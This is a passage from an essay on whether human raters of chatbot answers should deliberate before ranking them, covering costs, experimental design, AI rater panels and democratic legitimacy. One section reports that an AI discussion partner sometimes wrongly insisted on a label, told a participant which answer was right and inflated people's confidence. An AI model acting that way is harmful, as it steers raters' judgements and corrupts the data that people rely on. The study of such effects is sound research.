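5. Each rater ranks the answers again in private and can mark the disagreement as irresolvable.
6. The developer keeps both rankings and the reasons.

Raters have to make their first ranking before any discussion, because once they have heard the others they can no longer say what they would have thought alone. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, likewise recommends that experts label independently first, then reconcile only selected cases. Asking raters for written reasons with their first ranking may by itself improve their judgements, as it seemed to in the MicroTalk experiment.

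If raters rank three or more answers, a developer can count majority cycles, but each rater's recorded preferences will be transitive by construction. To test whether individual raters' preferences are transitive, the developer would have to show them each pair of answers separately.

Running a small pilot first makes sense because better instructions cost less than discussion. Kraus and Kroll suggest using the pilot to check whether disagreements come from the task design, ambiguous instructions, or raters' own judgement. Flawed instructions are common. *Thomson* cites an analysis in which 77 per cent of guidelines for human evaluation had at least one weakness, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case.

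### Which prompts should raters discuss?

Raters may rank answers differently because they are all unsure, or because each is sure of a different ranking. Discussion is more promising in the second case. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates the two cases by asking each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. It measures ambiguity by the average width of the ranges and disagreement by how little they overlap, with a correction because wide ranges are more likely to overlap by chance.

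Suppose one rater would accept any score from 0.2 to 0.4 for an answer, and another would accept 0.3 to 0.5. Half of the first range lies inside the second. A randomly placed range as wide as the second would cover about a fifth of the first, so the agreement is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the second rater had accepted 0.7 to 0.9, the agreement would be 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Two raters who accept every score from 0 to 1 get 1 − 1 = 0, because ranges that wide always overlap completely.

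Chen and Zhang add context to ambiguous items, such as the comment a post replied to, and send items with high disagreement to a discussion. For the painkiller prompt, the context might be the user's earlier messages. When an item scores high on both ambiguity and disagreement, they add context first, because earlier work suggests that people struggle to settle a disagreement without relevant information.

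They tested the two remedies on 50 pairs of words, which raters scored for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, which raters scored for toxicity. Groups of two or three people discussed the items and wrote general guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." New raters then scored the items using the guidelines.

Among the tenth of items with the most disagreement, disagreement fell by 22.2 per cent for word pairs and 11.2 per cent for comments. Among the most ambiguous tenth, added context reduced ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for word pairs and 25.7 per cent for comments. But a tenth of 50 items is only five, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. That tendency probably doesn't explain the whole fall in disagreement, since raters who scored the same items with added context did not disagree significantly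 less.

Using the guidelines on every item had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement. Chen and Zhang also simulated the complete procedure, which gives each item the remedy it seems to need. The average improvement was not significant, partly because at least 80 per cent of items received no remedy. The case for discussing only disputed items therefore rests more on cost than on proof that targeting works.

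A developer can look for likely disputes before paying any raters by having AI models label the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, and 60 per cent of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. People seem to be less reliable at predicting disputes. When the question was whether a sentence stated a relation, raters in the 2018 experiment predicted disagreement with 61 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent. They did no better than chance on sarcasm, which is closer to a matter of preference.

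Neither method finds mistakes that all the raters make, so raters also discuss a random sample of undisputed prompts. If they often change their minds about those, the developer is selecting too few prompts for discussion.

### How should they discuss them?

Each group in the 2018 experiment had one dissenter. When raters rank three answers, a group could instead include a supporter of each answer, if each has one. Mixing backgrounds as well as opinions should reduce the risk that like-minded raters push one another further in the same direction. Keeping groups small and separate preserves more independent information.

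Raters who learn that disagreement leads to extra work have a reason to guess what the others will say. Schaekermann and colleagues removed this incentive by giving every rater ten items in each later stage, adding new items to label when a rater had fewer than ten disputes. The researchers also chose text over voice or video, citing evidence that people reach better agreements when they can't be swayed by tone of voice. Short deadlines may be harmful, since time limits reduced the number of arguments and polarised the discussion in another study they cite.

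Pay should not depend on agreement. The researchers promised the 2018 raters $0.50 for each disputed item on which their whole group chose the correct answer. Few items had a known answer, so the researchers instead paid the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels. With preference data, such a bonus would only reward agreement.

The "irresolvable" option also needs a small change. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2018 data and found that raters had switched to this option on only about 3 per cent of all labels, a total that includes labels nobody discussed. Choosing it replaced the rater's own label. It would be better to ask for a ranking and then ask separately whether more discussion could settle the disagreement. Rater 3 could then give the developer both answers, "CAB" and "irresolvable".

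Final rankings alone can hide how much raters disagreed at first. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), three experts judged 43 suggestions for improving websites. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.38 when they worked alone and rose to 0.72 after a discussion aimed at consensus, although they changed only nine labels.

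Votes cast before deliberation also show which verdicts are doubtful. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate among AI judges removed the disagreement that had marked such cases. When a single vote could have changed a panel's result before the debate, the panel was right only 65.3 per cent of the time. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different AI models debated questions with known answers, and the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases that divided them. People may behave differently, but keeping their first votes costs almost nothing.

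### What would it cost?

Schaekermann and colleagues paid raters $1 for each of four ten-item stages, plus a $2 bonus for completing all four. A first label therefore cost $0.10. The three later stages and the bonus came to $5 for ten items, so having one rater deliberate on one item cost another $0.50.

Suppose a developer wants three raters for each of 1,000 items. Independent labelling takes 3,000 labels at $0.10 each, or $300. If the raters then deliberate on a disputed fifth of the items, the developer pays for 600 further judgements at $0.50 each, which brings the total to $600. Deliberating on every item brings the total to 3,000 × ($0.10 + $0.50), or $1,800.

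These rates are low. Raters who finished all four stages earned about $6 an hour, while Khadar and colleagues aimed to pay $15. Each stage in the 2018 experiment took about 15 minutes, so a first label took 1.5 minutes and deliberation took another 4.5. At $15 an hour, a first label would cost about $0.38 and deliberation another $1.13.

| 1,000 items, three raters each | At 2018 pay | At $15 an hour |
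|---|---|---|
| Independent labelling | $300 | $1,125 |
| Deliberation on a disputed fifth | $600 | $1,800 |
| Deliberation on everything | $1,800 | $4,500 |

*Cost before consensus bonuses, dropout, staff and software.*

Deliberating on the disputed fifth adds 60 per cent to the cost with hourly pay, compared with 100 per cent with the 2018 completion bonus, which made the later stages relatively expensive. Chen and Zhang paid participants more, at $20 for an hour that included ten discussions, or $2 per person per discussed item. At that rate, discussing 200 items in groups of three would cost $1,200.

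Dropout raises the cost of deliberation because a developer has to start more groups than it needs. Schaekermann and colleagues excluded 110 of their 418 groups because too many members, or the only dissenter, had left. Only 206 groups kept all three members. At the same rate of dropout, a developer would have to start about 271 groups to get 200 usable ones, or about 406 to get 200 complete ones. The 2018 price of deliberating on the disputed fifth would rise from $300 to as much as $407 for usable groups or $609 for complete ones, though people who leave early forfeit some of their pay. The stages started an hour apart, so raters had to spread an hour's work over more than three hours, which probably contributed to the dropout.

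Preference data would cost more per item because chatbot answers take longer to read than the single sentences and short reviews in the 2018 experiment. If every stage took three times as long, every figure in the hourly column would triple. Deliberating on a random sample of 40 of the 800 undisputed prompts would add only $60 at 2018 pay.

Hourly pay would also be fairer to raters with unusual views, who will be in more disputes. Khadar and colleagues warn that sending only unusual judgements to discussion could slow these raters down and leave them earning less than raters with mainstream views.

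### Could the money be better spent?

The $300 that pays for deliberation on 200 items could instead buy 3,000 more independent labels, enough to cover another 1,000 prompts or double the number of raters on each existing prompt.

When raters' errors are random, adding more raters is usually a better use of money than having them deliberate. Suppose each rater has a 75 per cent chance of picking the better of two answers, independently of the others. A majority of three is right 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 17 is right about 99 per cent of the time. Seventeen independent labels cost $1.70 at 2018 pay, slightly less than the $1.80 for three raters who deliberate. Discussion is worth paying for only when raters share mistakes that extra votes won't correct, or when the problem is how their preferences fit together.

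Buying labels for new prompts can be better still, according to Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*. They simulated annotators who were right 75 per cent of the time and trained simple models on the labels. With a small budget, collecting several labels per example worked best. Once the budget reached about 60,000 labels, collecting a single label for each of many more examples worked better. With annotators who were right only 55 per cent of the time, single labels became the better choice at about 4,000 labels.

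The implications for reward models are unclear. Companies have large budgets, which favours new prompts over repeated labels. But Lin and colleagues also found that repeated labels help more when a model is flexible enough to learn the noise in its data, and reward models are very flexible. Their simulated annotators made independent errors, so the results don't cover mistakes that most raters share. For test sets, Lin and colleagues consider accuracy more important than quantity.

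Discussion would be more cost-effective if its results applied to many prompts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer might try this. Two education experts had spent six months labelling what tutors said to pupils, discussing their disagreements every week and revising a codebook of 29 categories. The researchers had six AI models apply the earliest version of the codebook to 6,595 new utterances. Each expert then spent nearly three hours labelling 60 of the utterances on which the models disagreed, and explaining each choice. An AI model used these explanations to rewrite the codebook.

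AI annotators using the new codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent using the codebook that took six months and 53.4 per cent using the original. This is encouraging for using written reasons on disputed cases, but it does not show that three hours can replace six months of discussion, because the experts had already learned from those discussions when they wrote their explanations.

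### Could an AI replace the other raters?

An AI partner would remove the need to bring three people together at once. Khadar and colleagues tested one based on Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model. They instructed it to question people's reasoning without offering outside knowledge. The 133 participants each labelled two items, one from each of the 2018 experiment's tasks (sarcasm and relations), discussed both with the AI, and then labelled them again.

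On the relation sentences with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.52 to 64.79 per cent. In the earlier human-discussion data, it rose from 47.16 to 48.86 per cent. But Khadar and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a human or an AI partner. The two groups came from different websites years apart, and one group labelled two items while the other labelled at least ten. The human data also include many labels that nobody discussed because the raters already agreed. Those labels had little reason to change, so 48.86 per cent understates what discussion achieved on the labels that were discussed.

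The AI result is also smaller than it looks in percentages. It covers 71 labels, of which 38 were correct before the conversation and 46 afterwards. Correct labels rose from 20 to 29 out of 45 on sentences that did not state the relation, and fell from 18 to 17 out of 26 on sentences that did. The AI may have helped people reason, or may have nudged them towards the label "not expressed", which was correct more often. Khadar and colleagues found conversations in which the AI wrongly insisted that a relation must be explicit, and one in which it told a participant which label was more accurate. Other participants found it too agreeable, and one called it "an echo chamber".

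Confidence rose far more than accuracy. Across both tasks, the share of labels that participants were very sure about rose from 57.5 to 85.3 per cent. A developer who gave more weight to confident raters would be relying on confidence that the AI had inflated.

The AI partner did not save raters' time either. Participants averaged 15.4 minutes labelling and discussing two items, or 7.7 minutes per item, compared with about 6 minutes per item in the four stages of the human experiment. The savings come from avoiding dropout and waiting. The AI asked participants for their reasons, but they never heard another rater's. Rater 2 might have a better argument for BCA afterward but would still not know why Rater 3 dislikes vague medical advice.

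### Panels made up only of AI models

AI models already supply some preference judgements, so a developer might have them deliberate instead of people. On questions with a correct answer, groups of different models sometimes benefit from deliberating. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had three leading models forecast 202 events, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revise their own. The error score fell by about 4 per cent when all three had the same information, but groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

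*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* compared letting models discuss a question with only showing them each other's answers. When three small models estimated the number of discs in a jar, seeing the others' estimates helped, but discussion helped more. The best single model was still more accurate than the group, both on this task and at judging scientific papers and forecasting football results. However, the best model was not always the same one, so a developer who doesn't know which model to trust could still gain from using a group.

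Other results are less favourable. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best majority vote of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time. Every debating panel did between 0.69 and 3.29 per cent worse than its strongest member working alone. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) found that gains from debate depended on the strength and number of the models and did not generalise.

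Preferences are a harder test, because the models have to predict what people would choose. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences between chatbot answers that contained advertising. A majority vote of eight AI judges matched the human verdict (A, B or a tie) only about half the time. A small model trained on human preferences did better than the panel. He and colleagues also simulated their education experts' deliberation, but recovered only about half of the labels on which the real experts had agreed. On this evidence, AI panels are more useful for finding disputed prompts than for resolving the disputes.

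### A fair test

The most informative experiment would compare five ways of spending the same money. All raters would first rank three answers to each prompt alone. The researchers would then assign each group of three at random to one of these conditions:

| Condition | What happens after the first ranking | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing, and the savings pay for more prompts | The value of more data |
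| Reconsider only | Raters rank the answers again alone | The effect of a second look |
| Votes shown | Raters see the others' rankings, then rank again | The effect of knowing what others chose |
| Reasons shown | Raters also read the others' written reasons | The effect of one-way arguments |
| Live discussion | Raters reply to one another, then rank again | The effect of a real exchange |

Without the reconsider-only condition, a test on disputed prompts could be badly misleading. Suppose the researchers chose only prompts on which the first rankings formed a cycle. If raters ranked at random both times, their second rankings would form a cycle only 5.6 per cent of the time. Discussion would then appear to have removed about 94 per cent of the cycles even though it had no effect.

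If every condition has the same budget, the researchers should make two comparisons. The first should use the same prompts in every condition, to show how discussion changes a given set of rankings. The second should use all the data each budget buys, because a developer who chose independent labelling would get several times as many prompts for the same money. When counting cycles, the researchers should use three raters per prompt in every condition, since the chance of a cycle depends on the number of raters. They should also analyse each group under the condition it was assigned to, using the first rankings of anyone who drops out. Otherwise they would be comparing the most committed discussers with everyone else.

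#### What to measure

The main outcome would be the share of prompts with a majority cycle. Changes in proximity to single-peakedness (S) would be easier to detect but less important, because a low S often occurs without a cycle. When three raters rank three answers at random, S is at its minimum of two-thirds in 22 per cent of groups, and most of those groups have no cycle.

Raters should rank the same answers again several weeks later, to test whether they stick to their rankings more after discussion than after only a second look.

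It would also help to have two separate groups discuss each prompt. If discussion draws attention to something important in the answers, the two groups should reach the same majority ranking more often than groups that did not talk. If discussion increases agreement within each group but not between the groups, each may have settled on its own convention.

Finally, the researchers should train a reward model on the data from each condition and test how well it predicts the choices of fresh raters who took no part in the experiment. If most people working alone overlook a wrong dose, the fresh raters will overlook it too, and a reward model trained on independent labels will score better because it reproduces their mistake. Some of the fresh raters should therefore get balanced information and time to study the answers, and experts should check the factual claims. If one condition's reward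 model predicts informed raters better but hurried raters worse, the developer would have to decide which group the model should serve.

#### How large would the test have to be?

Cycles are uncommon, so the test needs many groups. Suppose deliberation halves their frequency from 8 to 4 per cent. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of observations in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

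Here p₁ is 0.08 and p₂ is 0.04. The value 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.84 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or roughly 550.

Each observation is one group ranking one set of three answers. The formula assumes that observations are independent, but they won't be if the same group ranks many sets. With ten sets per group and a correlation of 0.1 between a group's results, the number of observations required in each condition rises to about 1,045, or 105 groups.

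A starting cycle rate of 8 per cent may also be too high for ordinary prompts, since even random rankings produce cycles less often than that. If the true rates were 4 and 2 per cent, the test would need about 1,140 independent observations per condition. Choosing contentious prompts would help, because when three raters each have a different favourite but otherwise rank at random, a quarter of groups have a cycle.

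The cost would still be modest for an AI company. If each rater needs three minutes to rank three answers and another nine to discuss and re-rank them, each set of answers would cost $3 per rater at $15 an hour, or $9 per group of three. With 550 sets, the live-discussion condition would cost $4,950, and five conditions with equal budgets would cost about $25,000. Dropout could double that, and the repeat rankings, fresh raters and expert checks would add more.

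## Do deliberated preferences have a better claim to guide AI?

A well-run experiment could show that deliberation makes preference data more stable, or easier for a reward model to learn. That would make the data more useful, but it wouldn't show that a developer ought to follow them. Preference data have authority if a developer who disagrees with them still has a reason to train its model on them, just as a court's verdict binds people who think the court got it wrong.

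### What are raters for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. First, they may extend the designers' own judgement by rating answers as the designers would if they had time to read them all. The designers can then overrule any rating they think is wrong. Second, raters may supply evidence about a fact, such as a safe dose, or about what a community thinks. Designers who ignore good evidence are irrational. Third, raters may have authority, meaning their judgements count because of who they are. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer.

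| Role | A question that suits it | Who should answer | A suitable task, according to Coyne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers would | Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this true? | People with relevant knowledge | Whether a medication dose is correct |
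| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs |
| Authority | Should the assistant be able to say this? | A random, representative group | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits the extension role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters using a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement with their own labels. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne places in the evidence role.

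The painkiller prompt involves every role at once. The dose is a fact, the tone is largely up to the company, and reasonable people disagree about whether to give the figures to a stranger. A rater who is only told to "choose the better answer" has to guess which of these to judge. Coyne suggests that this guessing may partly explain why raters agree so little. If so, a developer could remove some of the incoherence by telling raters what to judge, which takes less work than holding a discussion.

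### What discussion adds or spoils

When raters are applying the designers' judgement on their behalf, they can settle a dispute most quickly by asking the designers, as OpenAI's raters could in a shared chat room. Raters who talk only to each other may remind one another of a guideline. They may also agree on an interpretation that the designers would reject, and their agreement gives the designers no reason to accept it.

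When raters supply evidence about a fact, discussion spreads knowledge but makes their judgments less independent. Suppose 15 raters each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. Their majority is right 95 per cent of the time. If they talk until they all agree, they provide only one opinion, which would have to be right 95 per cent of the time to do as well. A panel of three would need to be right only 78 per cent of the time to match three independent raters, and one member who knows the answer could easily make it more accurate than that. This is another argument for small, separate panels.

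Discussion is most harmful when a developer wants to know what a community already thinks. If 70 per cent of people find a joke offensive, but discussion lowers a panel's figure to 40 per cent, the panel's figure is a bad estimate. Discussion can still help raters predict other people's reactions, because one rater may know how an expression sounds to people the others never meet. A developer who keeps the rankings from before and after discussion can use the first set as evidence of existing opinion and the second as evidence of considered opinion.

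Under the authority role, Coyne's conditions for raters' standing are that they form a random or representative group and that the designers consent to be bound by them. Discussion doesn't give raters that standing. Three contractors who reason well still have no authority over anyone, and a legislature has some even when it votes without a debate. Agreement among raters is also no sign of quality in this role, so a developer that gives raters a say and then discards the panels that fail to agree is taking that say away. The developer also can't choose raters because they agree with the company and then cite their independence.

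Coyne thinks evidence and authority can be combined, and borrows the example of a jury from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to comply with a jury partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors are randomly selected. Anyone who wants deliberated preferences to guide AI is proposing something like a jury.

### The case for listening to people who have deliberated

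Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, describes deliberation as meeting as moral equals, exchanging reasons, considering evidence and staying open to a change of mind. His claim for the result is hypothetical, since a Deliberative Poll is meant to model "what the public would think" if people had a better opportunity to weigh the issue. The phrase is from his 1991 book, quoted in Traub's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* Conventional polls often record reactions to questions that people have barely considered. Ratings often record equally hasty reactions when a rater has 90 seconds to judge two long answers about paracetamol.

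Deliberative democrats also hold that a decision is more legitimate when the people it binds can be given reasons for it, so a majority needs better reasons as well as more votes. The philosopher Joshua Cohen requires "free public reasoning among equals who are governed by the decisions", as quoted in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* by Mouffe (2000), one of the approach's main critics.

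The reasons a panel gives during deliberation can be published. Suppose an assistant refuses to tell a user how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and the user learns that the panel feared the figures would lead to more overdoses. A researcher can test that belief, and if it is false, the panel should reconsider. If the user learned only that raters preferred the refusal by two to one, there would be no reasoning to dispute. Raters who work alone can also write down their reasons, but nobody has yet challenged those reasons.

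Cohen and his allies were writing about laws, which people can't opt out of. Someone who dislikes an assistant can usually try another, so a developer owes its users less justification than a parliament owes its citizens. The developer owes users more justification when a school or a benefits office has chosen the assistant for them.

### Raters are not the public

In Cohen's account, the equals who deliberate are also "governed by the decisions". But raters are mostly people who needed the work, and the users who live with the result have never heard of them. Fishkin told Traub that processes with self-selected participants give no meaningful insight into what the wider public believes, and participants on most rating platforms are self-selected.

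A developer could recruit participants by lottery, although even careful organisers find this hard. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood judge Deliberative Polls by the political scientist Robert Dahl's criteria for a democratic process, one of which is that everyone affected has a part in it. On average, about three-quarters of the people invited to a poll stayed away. Attendance ranged from 92 per cent of those invited in one Chinese poll to 4.1 per cent in an Argentinian one, and the people who came usually knew more about politics than those who didn't.

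Small panels create another difficulty. If a tenth of users belong to some minority, a random panel of three will include none of them 73 per cent of the time. Many panels taken together can still be representative. But nine out of ten panels that include anyone from the minority will have only one such member, and O'Flynn and Sood worry that people without a "critical mass" of others like them may lack the confidence to speak.

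It is also unclear who counts as the public. A Northern Irish poll on schools included only parents of school-age children, which left out future parents and everyone else who pays for schools. The problem is much worse for an assistant with users in a hundred countries. It is more honest to make a smaller claim, for instance that a random sample of adults in Brazil discussed the question and reached this view.

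### Why should anyone else defer to them?

Mini-publics are small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of everyone. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that even if the sampling is perfect, people who took no part have no reason to defer to them. Her argument draws on two claims by their supporters, that mini-publics mirror the population and that they filter out ill-informed opinion. The participants do mirror the population when they arrive, but if the filter works, their views change and they stop mirroring it.

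Lafont argues that the quality of the decisions would justify deferring to a random sample only if it beat every alternative, including panels of experts or panels that exclude anyone likely to be biased. It is also hard to see why ordinary people should vote at all if considered opinion always deserves to prevail. Nor can every citizen trust the participants on the grounds that they are similar people, because participants split on contested issues and the majority can't be similar to everyone. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty, for example, can't also trust the opposite advice from a chamber of commerce. In a later essay, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont likens calling participants "citizen-representatives" to the populist notion that a leader embodies the people.

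Suppose 60 per cent of users want the full answer about painkillers. A representative panel starts with the same split but favours the cautious answer after deliberating. A user who wanted the full answer is told that people like her changed their minds. But some panellists heard the same arguments and didn't, so she can't know whether she would have changed hers.

Defenders of Deliberative Polls compare them with juries. If a jury voted once before the trial and once after it, nobody would convict on the earlier vote. The comparison works well for questions of fact, such as what users do after reading a vague warning. It works less well for deciding how much risk an adult should be free to take, because people can still disagree about that after considering all the evidence.

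A better reply is that Lafont objects to moving decisions from the whole citizenry to a sample of it, but AI users don't have that decision-making power now. The company decides, so giving a panel a say takes nothing away from the public. Her argument is a good reason not to describe the panel's verdict as the public's consent, but it gives little reason to leave everything to the company.

Lafont also suggests uses for mini-publics that require no deference. A minority can cite the result to show that people who study an issue tend to adopt its view, and so reopen the argument with the majority. Everyone else could also vote on what a mini-public proposes. Traub describes how an Irish convention, two-thirds of it drawn at random from the public, backed putting same-sex marriage on the ballot, and the country approved it in a 2015 referendum. Users might similarly vote on a dozen principles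 proposed by a panel, although voting on 10,000 pairs of answers would be impractical.

### Who gets heard?

The political theorist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that good arguments can't remove prejudice from a discussion, because prejudice distorts it without appearing as a bad argument. A panel may discount a speaker without noticing. Iris Marion Young argued that valuing calm, orderly argument favours people with a certain education, and that stories and emotional appeals also belong in political discussion. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, conclude that deliberation's power to legitimise a decision depends on whether people take part as equals.

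Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, answers such critics with empirical evidence. O'Flynn and Sood summarise her earlier analysis of two online polls, in which women and less educated people spoke less. Once she adjusted for participants' prior knowledge and some other characteristics, social background no longer predicted speaking time. This is only partly reassuring, because the better informed spoke vastly more. If less educated people spoke less because they knew less about the topic, the adjustment explains the gap, but the other participants still heard less from them.

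People who talk more in a group don't necessarily have more influence, and the large study of group discussions found no general drift towards the views of advantaged members. Disadvantaged members might fare worse in rating work, because raters usually argue in writing and often in a second language. A private final ballot protects a rater's own vote but doesn't help the rater explain their reasons to the panel. Instructions that plainly say an experience counts as a reason would help. For example, a rater whose brother took an overdose after reading a vague leaflet has something useful to tell the panel, even if they don't present it as an argument.

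### Does a shared dimension hide a conflict?

Mouffe's objection is more fundamental, because more courteous deliberation wouldn't answer it. She holds that antagonism is a permanent part of politics and that a fully inclusive rational consensus is impossible. In her view, deliberative democrats treat any remaining conflict as a practical obstacle to consensus and neglect the passions and group loyalties that move people.

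Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a protocol that ends with private rankings. Deliberative Polls don't ask for consensus, and raters who agree on a dimension can still want opposite things. Her criticism is stronger when applied to the choice of dimension. If the painkiller panel agrees that the question is how much risk to accept, its rankings may well become single-peaked. But a rater who believes that adults are entitled to the facts about their own bodies, whatever the risk, will then appear in the data as someone with a high tolerance for risk, with no record of her objection to that framing.

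A developer makes this worse by rewarding panels for reaching a shared dimension, or by keeping only the panels that do. Proximity to single-peakedness is safer to measure afterwards than to use as a target. The written reasons should also record any rater who rejected the dimension itself.

### The company still asks the questions

Dahl's criteria include control of the agenda, and O'Flynn and Sood find that mini-publics do badly on this one. British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly to recommend a new electoral system but fixed the legislature at 79 seats, which ruled out systems that need more. O'Flynn and Sood call the way organisers put together briefing materials "woefully opaque". They also think fixed-choice questions reduce people's control, because people cannot raise concerns of their own. Preference data consist almost entirely of fixed choices. If none of the three painkiller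 answers mentions a poisons helpline, a rater who wants one included cannot say so by ranking them.

Sponsors can also ignore the result. Traub recounts how President Macron convened 150 randomly chosen citizens on climate policy, then passed over the most far-reaching of their 149 proposals. The participants rated the government's response 3 out of 10. By contrast, South Korea's president Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against nuclear power, agreed in advance to abide by a deliberative poll on two unfinished reactors, and the participants voted to build them. Mongolian law requires a deliberative poll before the government considers a constitutional amendment.

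Companies have some claim to decide for themselves. Coyne accepts that their property rights and the risk to their reputation support the extension role for matters such as style. That role also lets the public see who is responsible. The danger is that a company will claim to use raters in one role while using them in another. It might say that a representative panel made a controversial choice when its own staff selected the raters, wrote the briefing and overruled unwelcome verdicts. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", since blame seems to pass to the raters while the company keeps control.

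### Can an AI take part?

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined whether language models can deliberate on questions without a correct answer. Across 1,320 runs, groups of five AI agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies for two rounds. In another 660 runs, the agents answered the same questionnaires twice without discussing them.

The agents' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, against 2.98 for people in a European Deliberative Poll. But the agents had little to disagree about, since the average distance between two agents' answers was about 6.5 at the start, compared with 18.8 between two people. The Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well people's preferences match their reasons, rose by about 0.03 when the agents had instructions on good deliberation, and by about 0.10 in the human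 assemblies. The index fell on some ethically contested topics, such as begging in Uppsala.

Flechtner then gave the agents personas based on real participants' answers, in a pilot of 60 discussions. The agents now differed more than people do, with an average distance of 27.7, but the index did not improve. A simulation with personas can also easily misrepresent the public. On one energy topic, the 29 human participants fell into clusters of 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1, and each cluster supplied one agent, so one of the five agents represented a single person's view.

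These models are about a year old, and two rounds of messages are a poor substitute for several days of meetings, so newer models given more time to deliberate may well do better. A higher score would support using simulated panels as evidence, but it wouldn't give them authority, which depends on who the participants are. A simulated citizen doesn't have to live with the decision, and the people it imitates may not know that it exists.

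Mediation is different because real people still take part. Flechtner objects that people can rank the Habermas Machine's statements highly without having worked through their differences, because the model may just have found wording that everyone can tolerate. Flechtner accepts AI as a tool for translating, summarising information or prompting people to reflect, provided that people keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason. The boundary is blurry in practice, because an AI facilitator that summarises a discussion also selects which remarks to repeat.

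Zaghouani proposes safeguards that would let participants check such decisions. Every draft statement would include at least one minority criticism and a line identifying the remaining conflict. Participants could trace each clause to the comments behind it. One way to do this would be to have the system rewrite the clause without a particular comment and see whether it changes. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresent them, with extra challenges for under-represented groups, and veto the final text. The proposal is only a design, so how well participants would use these powers is unknown. Still, a mediator with these safeguards has a much better claim to speak for a group than one supported only by evidence that people liked its writing.

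### What would a claim to legitimacy need?

A developer might want to claim that its assistant answers questions about overdoses the way its users, on reflection, think it should. To support that claim, it would have to choose participants by lottery from a population it names and publish how many declined. Participants, or a body independent of the company, would also need some control over the agenda, including the power to add an answer, reject the briefing or say that the company has asked the wrong question.

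The developer would then publish the panel's reasons and votes, and record the dissenters' reasons in words the dissenters approve. Before the panel meets, the developer would commit either to follow the verdict or to explain publicly, by a set date, why it hasn't. The second option matters because a panel can make a dangerous mistake, and the developer remains responsible for what its assistant tells people.

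These requirements apply only when a developer tells the public that someone other than the company made the decision. Few preference datasets need to meet them. A company that wants its assistant to sound friendlier, for example, can ask anyone it likes.

A panel's claim to guide AI has little to do with whether its rankings avoid majority cycles. If one employee with stable, transitive preferences ranked every answer, the data would contain no cycles but would carry only the company's authority. A perfectly selected panel could argue for a weekend, publish everything and still divide equally between ABC, BCA and CAB, which is a majority cycle. Its judgements would deserve as much respect as before, but they wouldn't produce a winner. Whoever decides how to break the tie after seeing the rankings is choosing the answer, so the panel should agree on a method before anyone votes.
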